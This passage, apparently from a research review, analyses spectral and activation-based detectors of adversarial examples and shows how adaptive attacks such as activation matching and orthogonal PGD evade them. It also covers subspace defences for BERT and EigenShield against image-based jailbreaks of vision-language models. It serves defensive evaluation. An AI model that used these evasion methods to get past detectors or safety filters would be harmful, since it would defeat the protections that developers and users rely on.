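| 8/255 | 0%, 0.3% | 11%, 0.3% | 22%, 10% |
| 4/255 | 0.3%, 3% | 27%, 0.3% | 38%, 29% |
| 2/255 | 10%, 16% | 46%, 4% | 51%, 47% |
| 1/255 | 26%, 33% | 49%, 6% | 55%, 48% |

The ImageNet results are the best evidence in these papers that hidden activations can contain traces of an attack that are missing from the pixel spectrum. At a budget of 1/255, the pixel detector did no better than chance, while the feature-map detector caught 94% of the attacks with a false positive rate of about 16%. On CIFAR-10, the feature maps gave no advantage. At 2/255, both detectors flagged about 28% of clean images, and the feature-map detector missed more attacks. On the portraits, the feature-map detector was only slightly better than the pixel detector at the smaller budgets.

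Among these datasets, the feature maps helped against DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner only on the portraits, and only slightly. On CIFAR-10, the feature-map detector caught 53% of DeepFool images and 59% of Carlini–Wagner images, but it flagged clean images about as often. On VGG-16, the same kind of detector had reached AUCs of 0.80 and 0.78. The architecture, the selection of layers and the number of training images all differed between the two studies, so it is unclear which of them caused the drop.

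Lorenz and colleagues measured an attack's strength by the share of all images on which it both fooled the classifier and evaded the detector. By this measure, DeepFool succeeded on 47% of CIFAR-10 images and AutoAttack on 0.3%. The measure doesn't count false alarms, so even a useless detector can appear to stop attacks. A detector that flagged images by coin toss would halve any attack's success rate, but it would also reject half of all clean images.

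Their argument about the budget is sound as a warning about detectors, since a test at 8/255 alone provides very little evidence about smaller perturbations. It is less convincing as a criticism of the benchmark. AutoAttack is designed to cause errors in the classifier, not to evade a second model. Its objective also doesn't reward stopping early, so it may leave larger traces than an attack within that budget has to. These images are easy to detect, but other misleading images within 8/255 may not be.

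### What 87% accuracy means when attacks are rare

On CIFAR-10, Harder and colleagues' phase detector classified 86.8% of the images correctly in the Carlini–Wagner test, where half of the images were adversarial. Attacks would be far rarer in most applications. If one input in 1,000 were adversarial, and the detector caught 87% of adversarial inputs and wrongly flagged 13% of clean ones, it would flag about 150 clean inputs for every adversarial input it caught. This calculation assumes equal error rates because the paper does not give the two rates for this detector.

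Of 100,000 inputs, 100 are adversarial and 99,900 are clean. The detector flags 87 of the adversarial inputs and 12,987 of the clean ones, so only about one in 150 of its 13,074 alarms is correct.

The result depends heavily on how the errors divide between missed attacks and false alarms. A detector that catches 75% of attacks and flags 1% of clean inputs also has a balanced accuracy of 87%. Among the same 100,000 inputs, it would raise 1,074 alarms, of which 75, or one in 14, would be real. At a detection rate of 87%, the false positive rate would have to be below 0.09% for half of the alarms to be real.

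Even the near-perfect AutoAttack results do not meet this standard. A detector that catches every attack and flags 2% of clean inputs would raise about 2,100 alarms, of which 100 would be real. The experiments were also too small to show that the false positive rate is low enough. On CIFAR-10, Lorenz and colleagues divided 1,500 samples per attack into training and test sets, which left about 300 for testing. If a detector flags none of 300 clean images, its true false positive rate could still be as high as 1%, at 95% confidence.

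### The 2026 "spectral drift" study

A study from July 2026 applied Fourier analysis to the *change* in activations from one layer to the next. Arunan (2026), in *Detecting Neural Network Failures Through Spectral Analysis of Internal Activations*, defined spectral drift as

$$D_k = \lVert \mathcal{F}(A_k) - \mathcal{F}(A_{k+1}) \rVert_2,$$

where $A_k$ is the set of activations at the $k$-th measuring point and $\mathcal{F}$ is a short-time Fourier transform, which computes a spectrum within a window that slides along a signal. To obtain a signal, the method flattens each feature map into a single row. The stages of the classifier, ResNet-50, differ in their numbers of channels and positions, and the formula does not specify how to match them before subtracting. The hypothesis was that drift is larger when the network is about to make a mistake.

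On CIFAR-10 test images, the mean drift was 6.99 for wrong predictions and 6.86 for correct ones, with standard deviations of 1.06 and 1.01. The difference is statistically significant (p < 0.001) because the test set is large, but it is of almost no use for detection. If both distributions are normal, the AUC is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{6.99 - 6.86}{\sqrt{1.06^2 + 1.01^2}}\right) = \Phi(0.089) \approx 0.54,$$

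where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A threshold that flagged 5% of correct predictions would catch only about 7% of the errors.

Arunan accepted that drift alone is too weak and trained a detector on short-time Fourier spectra, wavelets (which describe a signal at several scales) and simple statistics such as variance, all taken from five points in the network. The AUC averaged 0.79 but varied widely across three training runs that differed only in their random starting point: 0.909, 0.500 (no better than chance) and 0.962.

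In the run that reached an AUC of 0.909, removing the Fourier features raised the AUC to 0.958. Arunan cautioned that the versions had trained for different lengths of time, and a difference of 0.05 means little when the starting point alone can change the result by 0.46. Still, the experiment offers no evidence that the Fourier features help. Removing the wavelets lowered the AUC by 0.038 and removing the statistics lowered it by 0.026, which are also small differences compared with 0.46.

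The evaluation has other problems. Training and the final test both used natural errors from the CIFAR-10 validation set, and the paper does not describe keeping the two sets separate. The comparison methods also did implausibly badly. A network is usually less confident when it is wrong, yet confidence alone had an AUC of only 0.505. On ResNet-18, a smaller network, the new detector had an AUC of 0.519.

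The later stages of training included FGSM and PGD images, but the reported tests used only natural mistakes, so they do not measure how well spectral drift, or the detector built around it, recognises adversarial examples.

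## 2020 onward: adaptive tests of detectors that read activations or transforms

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) estimated that almost no defences were tested with adaptive attacks in 2017, one third were in 2018, and nearly all were by 2020. They then attacked thirteen recent defences from leading machine-learning conferences and reduced the performance of every one to well below its published results. The developers of twelve confirmed the findings.

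Five of the thirteen defenses detect or reject adversarial inputs. None of the five computes a spectrum, but they show how an adaptive test done in good faith can miss a working attack.

### Why the adaptive tests missed working attacks

Roth and colleagues, who later studied the Jacobian's singular vectors, had proposed a detector in 2019 that adds random noise to an input. Let $m_i(x) = Z(x)_y - Z(x)_i$ be the lead of the predicted class $y$ over another class $i$ in the network's raw scores. The detector measures how much of that lead the noise $\eta$ removes on average:

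$$T_i(x) = m_i(x) - \mathbb{E}_\eta\big[m_i(x+\eta)\big].$$

Suppose noise reduces a clean image's lead from 5 to 4.5, for a score of 0.5. A PGD image might start with an abnormally large lead of 20 that drops to 8, for a score of 12. A Carlini–Wagner image that barely crosses into the wrong class might start with a lead of only 0.1 that drops to −6, for a score of 6.1. The detector catches both attacks because their scores are much higher than the clean image's.

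Roth and colleagues had tested an adaptive attack that averages its gradients over the noise. This made the wrong label more stable, but the attack still pushed the network towards extreme confidence, which the detector flagged. Tramèr and colleagues instead used PGD to match the attacked image's raw scores to those of a clean image from another class, so that the wrong label led by an ordinary margin. The original paper claimed a detection rate of 71.4% on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255. Matching the scores reduced it to 17%, and averaging over the noise as well reduced it to zero. An attacker can therefore control the size of the wrong label's lead, which is a problem for any detector that looks for near-ties between classes, as the late-layer detectors of Harder and colleagues may do.

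This attack applies the method that Sabour and colleagues introduced in 2015 to the final scores. The method also worked on hidden activations. In 2019, Li, Bradshaw and Sharma proposed a classifier that processes the activations of an inner VGG layer with three further networks and rejects inputs with unusual class probabilities. Tramèr and colleagues first tried and failed to minimise the rejection score directly. They then matched the VGG activations to those of a clean image from another class, and the attack succeeded every time. The label and the rejection score depend only on those activations, so a close enough match gives the input the clean image's label and nearly the same rejection score. This classifier uses a single layer, and matching several at once should be harder.

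The other three cases involve mistakes in the attack's objective or its code:

- One detector checks that an input's label is stable under noise and also that the input is not too far from a class boundary. Its developers attacked it with a sum of four loss terms, and their version of PGD left out the sign step. Tramèr and colleagues made a high-confidence adversarial image and blended it with the original, using a binary search to find a mixture that passed both checks. On CIFAR-10 this reduced accuracy to 0%, with no detections.
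- A second defence trains one detector per class on attacked images. The original attack raised the scores of all the wrong classes' detectors, although fooling the system requires raising only one. Attacking one class at a time reduced accuracy from 30% to 11% in one version of the defence and from 55% to 37% in another, at a false positive rate of 5%.
- A third works on speech. It transcribes the first half of a recording and compares the result with the first half of the full transcript. The original adaptive attack sometimes failed even with no limit on the perturbation, which points to a faulty attack, since enough added sound can always change a transcript. The corrected attack always succeeded, with a median distortion of 46 on a 65,536-step scale, compared with 41 for an undefended system.

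Tramèr and colleagues concluded that researchers already had the tools for a proper test but had used them badly. They also warned that automated attack suites such as AutoAttack cannot be applied directly to many detectors. Lorenz and colleagues used AutoAttack against the classifier alone, as did Rezaei, so these results do not show how a detector performs against an attack designed to evade it.

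### Two transforms placed in front of a classifier

Two more of the thirteen defences use a spectral transform, though to clean up the image rather than to detect an attack. The first keeps the largest coefficients of the image's discrete cosine transform, rebuilds the image and classifies the result. Its developers claimed more than 75% accuracy on MNIST when an attacker can change up to 55 pixels. That was suspicious, because changing 25 pixels can be enough to make people read a digit differently. Every step of the transform is differentiable, so Tramèr and colleagues ran an ordinary attack through the whole system. The attack needed to change a median of 14.8 pixels, compared with 15 for a network with no defence.

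ME-Net deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image, in one version by thresholding its singular values. In the original test, the CIFAR-10 classifier kept 35% accuracy at a perturbation budget of 8/255. Tramèr and colleagues averaged each gradient over 40 random deletions, and accuracy fell to 15%. They also found that the singular-value step hardly changed the image after the deletions. The classifier kept about 10% accuracy even without the preprocessing, so the remaining robustness probably came from training on damaged images.

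### Working on one objective at a time

Adaptive attacks on detectors usually minimise a weighted sum $L + \lambda g$, where $L$ is the classifier's loss for the attacker's chosen class and $g$ is the detector's score. In *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021) showed that this can fail because the attack uses up its perturbation budget on a goal it has already met, a problem they called perturbation waste.

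Suppose each goal is met when its score is below zero, and the search finds two candidates. The first scores 0.5 for the classifier and −3 for the detector, so the detector accepts it but the classifier still labels it correctly. The second scores −0.2 for both, so it is a successful attack. If the detector score has weight $\lambda = 1$, the sums are −2.5 and −0.4, and minimising the sum selects the first candidate, which fails. A weight below 0.25 would select the second, but the attacker doesn't know this in advance, and the right weight may change during the search.

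Bryniarski and colleagues proposed two remedies. The selective attack lowers $L$ until the classifier gives the chosen label, then lowers $g$, and switches back if the label changes. The orthogonal attack also switches, but removes from each step the part that would affect the other goal. While working on the classifier, it follows

$$\nabla L - \frac{\nabla L \cdot \nabla g}{\lVert \nabla g \rVert_2^2}\,\nabla g.$$

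For example, let $\nabla L = (1, 2)$ and $\nabla g = (1, -1)$. A small step against $(1, 2)$ lowers the classifier's loss but raises the detector's score. The formula gives $(1.5, 1.5)$, and a small step against this vector lowers the loss and, to first order, leaves the detector's score unchanged.

They tested the orthogonal attack on four detectors that nobody had yet broken, and the selective attack on all of them except the steganalysis detector, which was too slow. Each detector uses different information:

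- The honeypot defence trains the classifier with planted weaknesses that attacks tend to exploit. It compares an input's neuron activations with the average activations that those weaknesses produce, and flags a close match.
- Dense-layer analysis, which Sperl, Kao and colleagues (2019), in *DLA*, proposed for images, text and audio, feeds the activations of the classifier's fully connected layers to a second network. Sperl and colleagues reported that adaptive attacks with full knowledge could not easily bypass it.
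- The sensitivity inconsistency detector runs the input through the original classifier and through a second one that begins with a weighted wavelet transform. It uses the differences between the two sets of class predictions, not the wavelet coefficients themselves.
- The steganalysis detector borrows from methods for finding messages hidden in images. It calculates the differences between neighbouring pixels and counts how often one difference follows another. The row 10, 11, 11, 13 gives differences of −1, 0 and −2, for example, and so two such pairs.

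The table gives the share of attacks that reached a randomly chosen wrong class and evaded the detector. Where both attacks were run, it gives the result of the better one. Budgets are the maximum change per pixel, with pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Detector | Original paper, budget 0.01 | New attack, budget 0.01 | Same, with half of clean images rejected | New attack, budget 0.031 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
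| Honeypot | 2% | 100% | 93% | 100% |
| Dense-layer analysis | at most 13% | 83% | 44% | 100% |
| Sensitivity inconsistency | at most 9% | 93% | 77% | 100% |
| Steganalysis | 3% | 98.8% | 54% | 100% |

Except in the fourth column, the new results are for a false positive rate of 5%. Dense-layer analysis was the hardest detector to evade at the smaller budget, where the selective attack succeeded 83% of the time and the orthogonal attack only 37%. The steganalysis result is somewhat less direct than the rest, because Bryniarski and colleagues rebuilt that detector in other software and replaced its original classifier, which has no usable gradient, with a small neural network.

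The honeypot and dense-layer results are the most relevant to hidden activations. They show that a signal in the activations can detect standard attacks well and still be easy for an adaptive attack to remove. But none of the four detectors applies a Fourier transform to feature maps.

### What this implies for SpectralDefense

Harder and colleagues left open whether SpectralDefense resists adaptive attacks, and neither Tramèr's group nor Bryniarski's attacked it. For now, its resistance has to be judged from its design.

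The version with logistic regression has a gradient almost everywhere. Write one Fourier coefficient of an $N \times N$ feature map $h$ as $F = \lvert F\rvert e^{i\varphi}$, and let $\theta = 2\pi(lm+kn)/N$ for frequency $(l,k)$ and position $(m,n)$. Then

$$\frac{\partial \lvert F\rvert}{\partial h(m,n)} = \cos(\theta+\varphi), \qquad \frac{\partial \varphi}{\partial h(m,n)} = -\frac{\sin(\theta+\varphi)}{\lvert F\rvert}.$$

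The gradient of a Fourier coefficient's magnitude is never larger than 1, so an attacker can easily follow it. The gradient of its phase becomes very large when the coefficient is near zero. On a 2 × 2 feature map, the phase gradient is zero wherever it exists, because each phase is either 0 or 180 degrees and can only jump between them. The last layers of VGG-16, which were very useful for detecting DeepFool, have maps of this size. To change these phases, an attacker would need a smooth substitute for the jump or a different objective.

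Matching activations avoids the problem for magnitudes. The Fourier transform multiplies the distance between any two $N \times N$ maps by $N$, and taking magnitudes never increases that distance. If an attacked image's activations on a 4 × 4 map are within 0.1 of a clean image's, their Fourier magnitudes are within 0.4. A logistic regression with moderate weights would then give both images similar scores. This bound does not hold for phases, again because of coefficients near zero.

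How close a match an attacker could achieve is unknown. Sabour and colleagues achieved much closer matches in the last hidden layer than in an early one, and SpectralDefense normally uses six layers together. The random-forest version that Lorenz and colleagues used has no useful gradient, but an attacker could train a smooth substitute and rely on the attack transferring. All of this makes a successful attack plausible, and the record of other detectors makes it likely, but a usable gradient does not prove that an attack would succeed, so the attack still has to be run.

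### Checking claims against the best classifiers

Readers can check a detection result against Tramèr's theorem even without an adaptive test. The theorem shows how to convert a detector robust at distance $\varepsilon$ into a slow classifier robust at $\varepsilon/2$. The same factor of two appears in error-correcting codes. If a sender repeats each bit three times, only 000 and 111 are valid, so a receiver can detect up to two errors but correct only one.

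To apply the theorem, Tramèr converted published error rates into a minimum robust accuracy:

$$\text{robust accuracy} \;\geq\; 1 - (\text{false positive rate} + \text{miss rate} + \text{classifier's error on clean inputs}).$$

The table compares five detectors already discussed with the best ordinary classifiers at half the distance, as of 2021.

| Detector | Dataset and budget | Accuracy implied at half the budget | Best classifier there |
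|---|---|---|---|
| Low-variance components of pixels (Hendrycks and Gimpel) | ImageNet, 10/255 | at least 76% | 30% |
| Mahalanobis distance | CIFAR-10, 20/255 | at least 81% | 59% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | MNIST, $L_2$ 4.2 | at least 99% | 72% |
| Kernel density and dropout (Feinman and colleagues) | CIFAR-10, $L_2$ 2.7 | at least 43% | 36% |
| Change in scores under noise (2019) | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | at least 66% | 79% |

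Most of these papers tested only fixed attacks and never claimed a breakthrough in classification, so the most likely explanation is that stronger attacks would have done better. An adaptive test can fail the check too. In 2021, Raghuram and colleagues tested a detector on MNIST with adaptive attacks of $L_2$ length up to 8.9 and reported that it still worked. But a length of 8.9 is much greater than the average distance between a digit and the nearest digit of another class, so an attacker allowed changes that large could turn one digit into another.

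The noise detector in the last row of the table passes the check because its claim is modest compared with the best classifier, yet Tramèr and colleagues had already reduced its detection rate to zero. Passing is therefore no evidence of robustness, though there is still reason to suspect a detector that fails.

The same arithmetic applies to the AutoAttack results of Lorenz and colleagues. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, their feature-map detector caught every AutoAttack image with a false positive rate of about 2%. If it caught every possible attack within that budget, and the classifier's ordinary error rate were 5%, the result would imply a classifier with 93% robust accuracy at 4/255. The best classifier reached 79% at 4/255. It is much more likely that AutoAttack makes images that are unusually easy to detect.

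The main limit of the argument is that the constructed classifier is far too slow to run. Slow classifiers may well be more robust than fast ones, so an impressive detector need not be surprising. Tramèr's reply, explicitly based on the current state of the field, is that nobody knows how to use extra computation to gain robustness, and that current classifiers seem to lack training data, which the construction doesn't add. Results with mathematical guarantees closely match the factor of two. The best certified classifier had 39% accuracy at 4/255, and a certified detector had 37% at 8/255.

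The proof also requires a true distance, for which a detour is never shorter than the direct route. The size of an adversarial patch (a visible sticker or printed pattern) does not meet this requirement, so the theorem does not cover patches.

### Detectors trained against adaptive attacks

A defender can train a detector on the adaptive attack that defeated it. Metzen and colleagues tried this in 2017. Lapid, Dubin and Sipper did it with Bryniarski and colleagues' orthogonal attack in *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* (2024). The detectors in the 2024 paper are ordinary VGG and ResNet image networks, retrained to label an image clean or adversarial from its pixels rather than from the classifier's activations.

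Before the new training, the detectors separated PGD images from clean ones perfectly (AUC 1.00), but against the orthogonal attack their average AUC was 0.13 on CIFAR-10 and 0.00 on both SVHN (photographed house numbers) and a 50-class subset of ImageNet. The detectors nearly always scored the attacked images as cleaner than the clean ones. After 20 further rounds of training on orthogonal attacks, the average AUC was at least 0.98 on all three datasets. At a budget of 16/255 and a false positive rate of 5%, the attack's average success rate on CIFAR-10 fell from 84% to 1%.

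The numbers are striking, but the tests used the attack from training and a close relative, the selective attack. Tramèr and colleagues had pointed out that for any given attack, someone can build a weak defence that stops it. Bryniarski and colleagues advised against applying their own method to new defences without adapting it.

The results also suggest that the attack was not working properly. Lapid and colleagues found that it generally succeeded less often as the budget grew, which they attributed to better detection. However, an attacker allowed to change each pixel by up to 16 levels can also change it by only 4, so a larger budget cannot make the best possible attack worse. The orthogonal attack succeeded up to 17% of the time at some budgets, so the near-zero rates at 16/255 probably understate what an attacker could do.

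Tramèr's check supports the same conclusion. One of the CIFAR-10 classifiers, a VGG-13, had 94.2% clean accuracy, and none of the attacks tested at 16/255 evaded its detector at a 5% false positive rate. If the detector caught every attack of that size, this would imply at least 89% robust accuracy at 8/255. The best classifier that Lorenz and colleagues cited in 2021 reached about 67% at 8/255.

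Lapid and colleagues also observed that the attack's loss, which used to drop to zero within a few steps, now levelled off at values orders of magnitude higher. They took this as evidence of resilience, but the loss could also have stopped falling because training had made the gradients uninformative. Only testing with other kinds of attack can distinguish these explanations. The per-class detectors that Tramèr and colleagues had earlier attacked did gain some real robustness from training on attacks, but less than their developers had measured.

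### A wavelet defence for object detectors

In April 2026, Zhang, Chang and colleagues reported a spectral defence that partly withstood adaptive attack, in *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition*. (They are a different team from the Zhang and colleagues who attacked separate frequency bands.) The defence protects object detectors, which are networks that draw boxes around people or things in a picture. The attacker holds a printed patch or wears patterned clothes to avoid being detected.

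The defence analyses the image with Haar wavelets, which, unlike Fourier waves, show where in the picture a pattern lies. For each 2 × 2 block of brightness values $a, b$ over $c, d$, the first level computes three differences:

$$\tfrac12(b+d-a-c), \qquad \tfrac12(c+d-a-b), \qquad \tfrac12(a+d-b-c).$$

The block (0.9, 0.1) over (0.1, 0.9) gives 0, 0 and 0.8, while the lower-contrast block (0.50, 0.55) over (0.50, 0.55) gives 0.05, 0 and 0. The method combines the three values into one intensity, smooths it over neighbouring blocks, and blurs the image wherever the intensity exceeds 0.17. It repeats this on coarser versions of the image, with corresponding thresholds. The object detector then runs on several versions of the blurred image, and the method merges the resulting boxes. Zhang and colleagues used an object detector that other researchers had trained on small pixel perturbations.

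The wavelet defence was tested against three adaptive attacks, all designed with full knowledge of it. The first follows the gradient through both the blurring and the object detector. The second adds a penalty on the wavelet coefficients. The third keeps the patch's brightness within a range of 0.17, too narrow to trigger the threshold. Performance was measured by average precision, which runs from 0 to 100% and falls when the object detector misses people or draws false boxes. Against a patch, the wavelet method scored 72%, 72% and 59% under the three attacks with a normally trained object detector, and 90%, 88% and 93% with an adversarially trained one.

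| Defence | Patch | Tiled clothing pattern | Camouflage clothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Wavelets alone | 59% | 16% | 5% |
| Adversarial training alone | 55% | 29% | 40% |
| Both | 88% | 70% | 55% |

Combining wavelets with adversarial training works much better than using either alone. With only the wavelets, the network detects almost no one wearing adversarial clothing, so the defence depends on adversarial training. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) notes that this training scales poorly with model size, does not carry over to other kinds of perturbation, and lowers accuracy on clean inputs.

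A stronger attack probably exists, for two reasons. First, the penalty attack used a weighted sum with the weight fixed at 1, which risks the waste that Bryniarski and colleagues described. Against the wavelets alone, it did no better than the attack without a penalty. Second, the reasoning behind the combination has a gap. Zhang and colleagues proved that small pixel changes produce small wavelet coefficients. They then concluded the converse, that an attacker who keeps the coefficients small must make small pixel changes, which adversarial training covers. This does not follow, because a plain grey square has coefficients of zero inside its edges, however much it differs from the shirt behind it. The low-contrast patch came close to testing this gap and failed against the full defence, but it was only one attempt.

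Zhang and colleagues also replaced the wavelets with a Fourier transform and with a cosine transform. Average precision against the patch was 55.5% and 55.4% respectively, the same as for adversarial training with no transform. Both transforms were applied to pixels, not feature maps, but the results show that a spectral step does not always improve a defence that works.

### What a convincing test must report

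The failures above extend the advice that Carlini and Wagner gave in 2017. A convincing test should report at least the following:

1. The detection rate at a false positive rate of 1% or 5%, along with the classifier's error on clean inputs. Tramèr could not apply the theorem to papers that gave only an AUC.
2. An adaptive attack that the researchers designed after they had fixed every detail of the defence. If they change the detector afterwards, they need a new attack. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) compares this final attack to evaluating a model on its test data.
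3. More than one attack objective. One should target the classifier and the detector without a fixed weighted sum, and another should match the activations of a clean image in every layer the detector uses.
4. The share of images on which *at least one* attack succeeds. Two attacks that each fool the system on a different half of the images have a success rate of 50% apiece, but an attacker who tries both always wins.
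5. Success rates over a range of budgets. They should rise with the budget and reach 100% when there is no limit. If they don't, the attack is faulty.
6. Evidence that the search had finished, such as results with more steps, more random starting points and an attack that needs no gradients. An adaptive attack that does no better than an unaware one is also suspect.

Researchers testing a spectral detector should run the same attacks on a second detector trained on the same activations without the spectral transform. If both detectors do equally well, the classifier's protection does not come from the transform.

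## 2024 onward: singular values and subspaces in language and vision-language models

Most of the detectors so far work on image classifiers, where an attacker can change the input by a few brightness levels. An attacker cannot change text so slightly and has to replace or misspell words. The hidden activations are still lists of numbers, so researchers can compare a sentence's activations before and after an attack. Vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, are also vulnerable to pixel attacks, but the attacker may want a false description or a harmful answer instead of a wrong label.

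### Three spectra from one test set

*Subspace Defense* examines BERT, a language model that condenses a sentence into one vector of activations, which a linear classifier uses to label the sentence. The test sentences are film reviews from the SST-2 dataset, labelled positive or negative. The rows of a matrix $H$ are the vectors of the clean reviews, and the rows of $H'$ are the vectors of the same reviews after an attack, so $D = H' - H$ contains the perturbations. The singular values of $H$ and $D$ fall off quickly, while those of $H'$ fall off more slowly. The paper presents this contrast as evidence that clean features and perturbations occupy nearly separate subspaces.

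The argument depends on rank, the number of non-zero singular values. For any two matrices of the same size,

$$\mathrm{rank}(H + D) \;\leq\; \mathrm{rank}(H) + \mathrm{rank}(D).$$

The two sides are equal only if the rows of $H$ and the rows of $D$ have no direction in common, and neither do their columns. Suppose there are two reviews and two units, with three possible perturbations:

$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ -3 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \quad D_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad D_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \quad D_3 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 0 & -1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

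The clean matrix $H$ has one non-zero singular value, 4.24. $D_1$ moves both reviews along the second unit, which the clean reviews do not use, and $H + D_1$ has two non-zero singular values, 4.24 and 1.41. $D_2$ moves them along the first unit, and $H + D_2$ has only one, 4.47. $D_3$ also uses the second unit but pushes the two reviews in opposite directions, in proportion to their clean activations. $H + D_3$ therefore has only one non-zero singular value, even though the clean features and the perturbation lie along perpendicular directions.

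In practice, matrices rarely have singular values of exactly zero, so the speed of decay is used in place of rank. Two nearly separate subspaces would produce the slow decay seen in $H'$, but the decay does not measure how separate they are, since even two directions only ten degrees apart give a sum of rank two. The share of $D$'s energy that lies within the leading clean directions would measure the separation more directly.

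These spectra aren't detectors either, because $D$ requires both versions of every review and the spectrum of $H'$ describes a set of attacked reviews rather than a single input. A detector could score each review by how much of its vector lies outside the leading clean directions, but this would be a version of the 2016 low-variance detectors, and an attacker could try to evade it in the same way.

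### Projecting onto the clean directions

*Subspace Defense* uses the leading clean directions to filter the activations instead of to flag inputs. If $V_p$ contains the first $p$ right singular vectors of $H$, the filter replaces a vector $h$ with

$$\hat h = V_p V_p^\top h.$$

Bhagoji and colleagues had applied a similar projection to pixels in 2017. On BERT, projecting onto the $p$ leading directions of the clean reviews kept clean accuracy high even when $p$ was small, and it improved accuracy under TextFooler, an attack that replaces words with similar ones. Projecting onto the leading directions of the attacked reviews did not improve accuracy under attack. Some attacks still worked after the clean projection. Since the classifier then received only the $p$ clean coordinates, these attacks must have changed those coordinates, so perturbations and clean features overlap in some directions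 that affect the label.

For its main results, the paper replaces the fixed projection with a trained one. Two linear layers reduce BERT's 768 activations to a few numbers and expand them again, and 5 to 10 numbers worked best. Training penalises the difference between the original and reconstructed vectors, and any statistical dependence between the kept and discarded parts. The paper combines this with adversarial training. The table shows accuracy under TextFooler on SST-2, longer film reviews from IMDB and news articles from AG News.

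| Defence | SST-2 | IMDB | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.1% | 5.3% | 14.7% |
| Adversarial training alone | 29.4% | 34.7% | 33.2% |
| Trained projection alone | 36.4% | 45.5% | 41.0% |
| Both | 46.3% | 78.6% | 49.3% |

(The paper also gives 43.6% for the combination on SST-2, which may be the same figure with two digits swapped.) Clean accuracy fell by at most slightly more than one percentage point. Without the penalty on dependence, the combination reached only 26.5% on SST-2, less than adversarial training alone.

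TextFooler chooses replacement words by querying the model under attack, and in these tests that model included the projection. The average number of queries per SST-2 review rose from 90 to 167. Querying the defended model makes the test more demanding than an attack that ignores the defence, but TextFooler always follows the same search procedure, whereas an attacker who knew the projection could look for words that most change the few remaining coordinates. The benefit also varies by task. On QQP, where the model decides whether two questions mean the same thing, the combined method reached 34% under TextFooler, while an earlier defence reached 47%.

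### How strong a direction must be to stand out from noise

Noise alone gave eigenvalues from 0.25 to 2.25 in the earlier Marchenko–Pastur example, with 1,000 dimensions, 4,000 samples and variance 1. This range is called the bulk. The spiked covariance model adds one direction $u$ (a unit vector) with extra variance $\theta$:

$$\Sigma = \sigma^2 I + \theta\, u u^\top.$$

With unlimited data, this direction would appear as an eigenvalue of $\sigma^2 + \theta$, however small $\theta$ was. With $N$ samples in $d$ dimensions and $q = d/N$, an eigenvalue separates from the bulk only if

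$$\theta > \sigma^2 \sqrt{q}, \qquad \text{and it then lies near}\quad (\sigma^2 + \theta)\left(1 + \frac{q\,\sigma^2}{\theta}\right).$$

In the example, $\sqrt{q}$ is 0.5, so a direction with extra variance 0.4 cannot be detected from the eigenvalues. When the extra variance is 0.5, the predicted eigenvalue is exactly 2.25, the edge of the bulk. When it is 1, the eigenvalue is 2.5, just outside the bulk, and when it is 3, the eigenvalue is 4.33. Even a detectable direction may be hard to estimate precisely. The squared cosine of the angle between the estimated and true directions is only about 0.6 when the extra variance is 1, and about 0.9 when it is 3.

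Three numbers in this calculation are easy to confuse. At the threshold, the extra variance is 0.5, the total variance along the direction is 1.5, and the sample eigenvalue is 2.25. *EigenShield* (Darabi, Naik and colleagues, 2025) states the condition correctly in its main text, but its appendix compares the extra variance with 2.25 instead of 0.5. *EigenTrack* compares it with 1.5. A direction with extra variance 1 would fail both incorrect conditions, although its eigenvalue lies outside the bulk.

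The threshold also falls as the prompt gets longer, so the same pattern could be visible in a long prompt but not in a short one. In a model with 4,000 dimensions, a direction must add at least 2.8 times the noise variance to stand out in a 500-token prompt, and at least 8.9 times in a 50-token prompt.

Real activations do not meet the assumptions behind these numbers. Neighbouring tokens depend on each other, and some dimensions vary much more than others, so clean inputs also produce eigenvalues outside the bulk. Such an eigenvalue shows that the activations have structure, but not whether an attack caused it.

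### EigenShield: filtering an image's embedding

EigenShield is a defence against jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to produce content its developers trained it to refuse. In this case the attacker perturbs an image and pairs it with a harmful or provocative text prompt. The defence uses both the image and its embedding, the numbers that the vision-language model computes from it. It decomposes the image into eigenvectors and eigenvalues, keeps the eigenvectors whose eigenvalues exceed a threshold, and projects the embedding onto them:

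$$e_{\text{filtered}} = E E^\top e,$$

where the columns of $E$ are the eigenvectors it keeps. The model then receives the filtered embedding with the original text. So the spectrum comes from the input, but the filter acts on the embedding. The formula leaves open how eigenvectors computed from an image come to have the same length as the embedding.

Darabi and colleagues call the components above the threshold "causal" and those below it "correlational". To set the threshold, they start with directions whose eigenvalues lie outside the bulk. For each one, they train small generative models to reconstruct image features from an image's coordinate along that direction, and measure the error on ten splits of the data. The direction's score is

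$$\alpha = e^{\,\text{median error} \,-\, \text{10th-percentile error}}.$$

They keep the 75% of directions with the lowest scores and set the threshold to the smallest eigenvalue among them.

This procedure has two weaknesses. The score measures the consistency of the error, not its size, so a direction that is equally useless on all ten splits gets the best possible score, 1. The single threshold can also readmit rejected directions. For example, if four directions have eigenvalues 9, 6, 5 and 4 and the method rejects the one with 5, the threshold becomes 4 and the rejected direction still passes. The name "causal" therefore reflects an assumption that large components determine the output, which this procedure does not test.

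The table shows how often the attacks produced harmful text, according to a toxicity classifier. HarmBench contains harmful requests, and RealToxicityPrompts contains sentence openings that tend to lead to toxic continuations.

| Model | HarmBench: undefended, filtered | RealToxicityPrompts: undefended, filtered |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 65.7%, 24.4% | 81.6%, 19.2% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 55.2%, 22.5% | 37.2%, 20.4% |
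| InstructBLIP | 10.6%, 4.5% | 59.8%, 41.2% |
| Qwen2-VL | 7.6%, 2.7% | 30.4%, 17.3% |
| Florence-2 | 15.2%, 3.5% | 36.5%, 18.8% |

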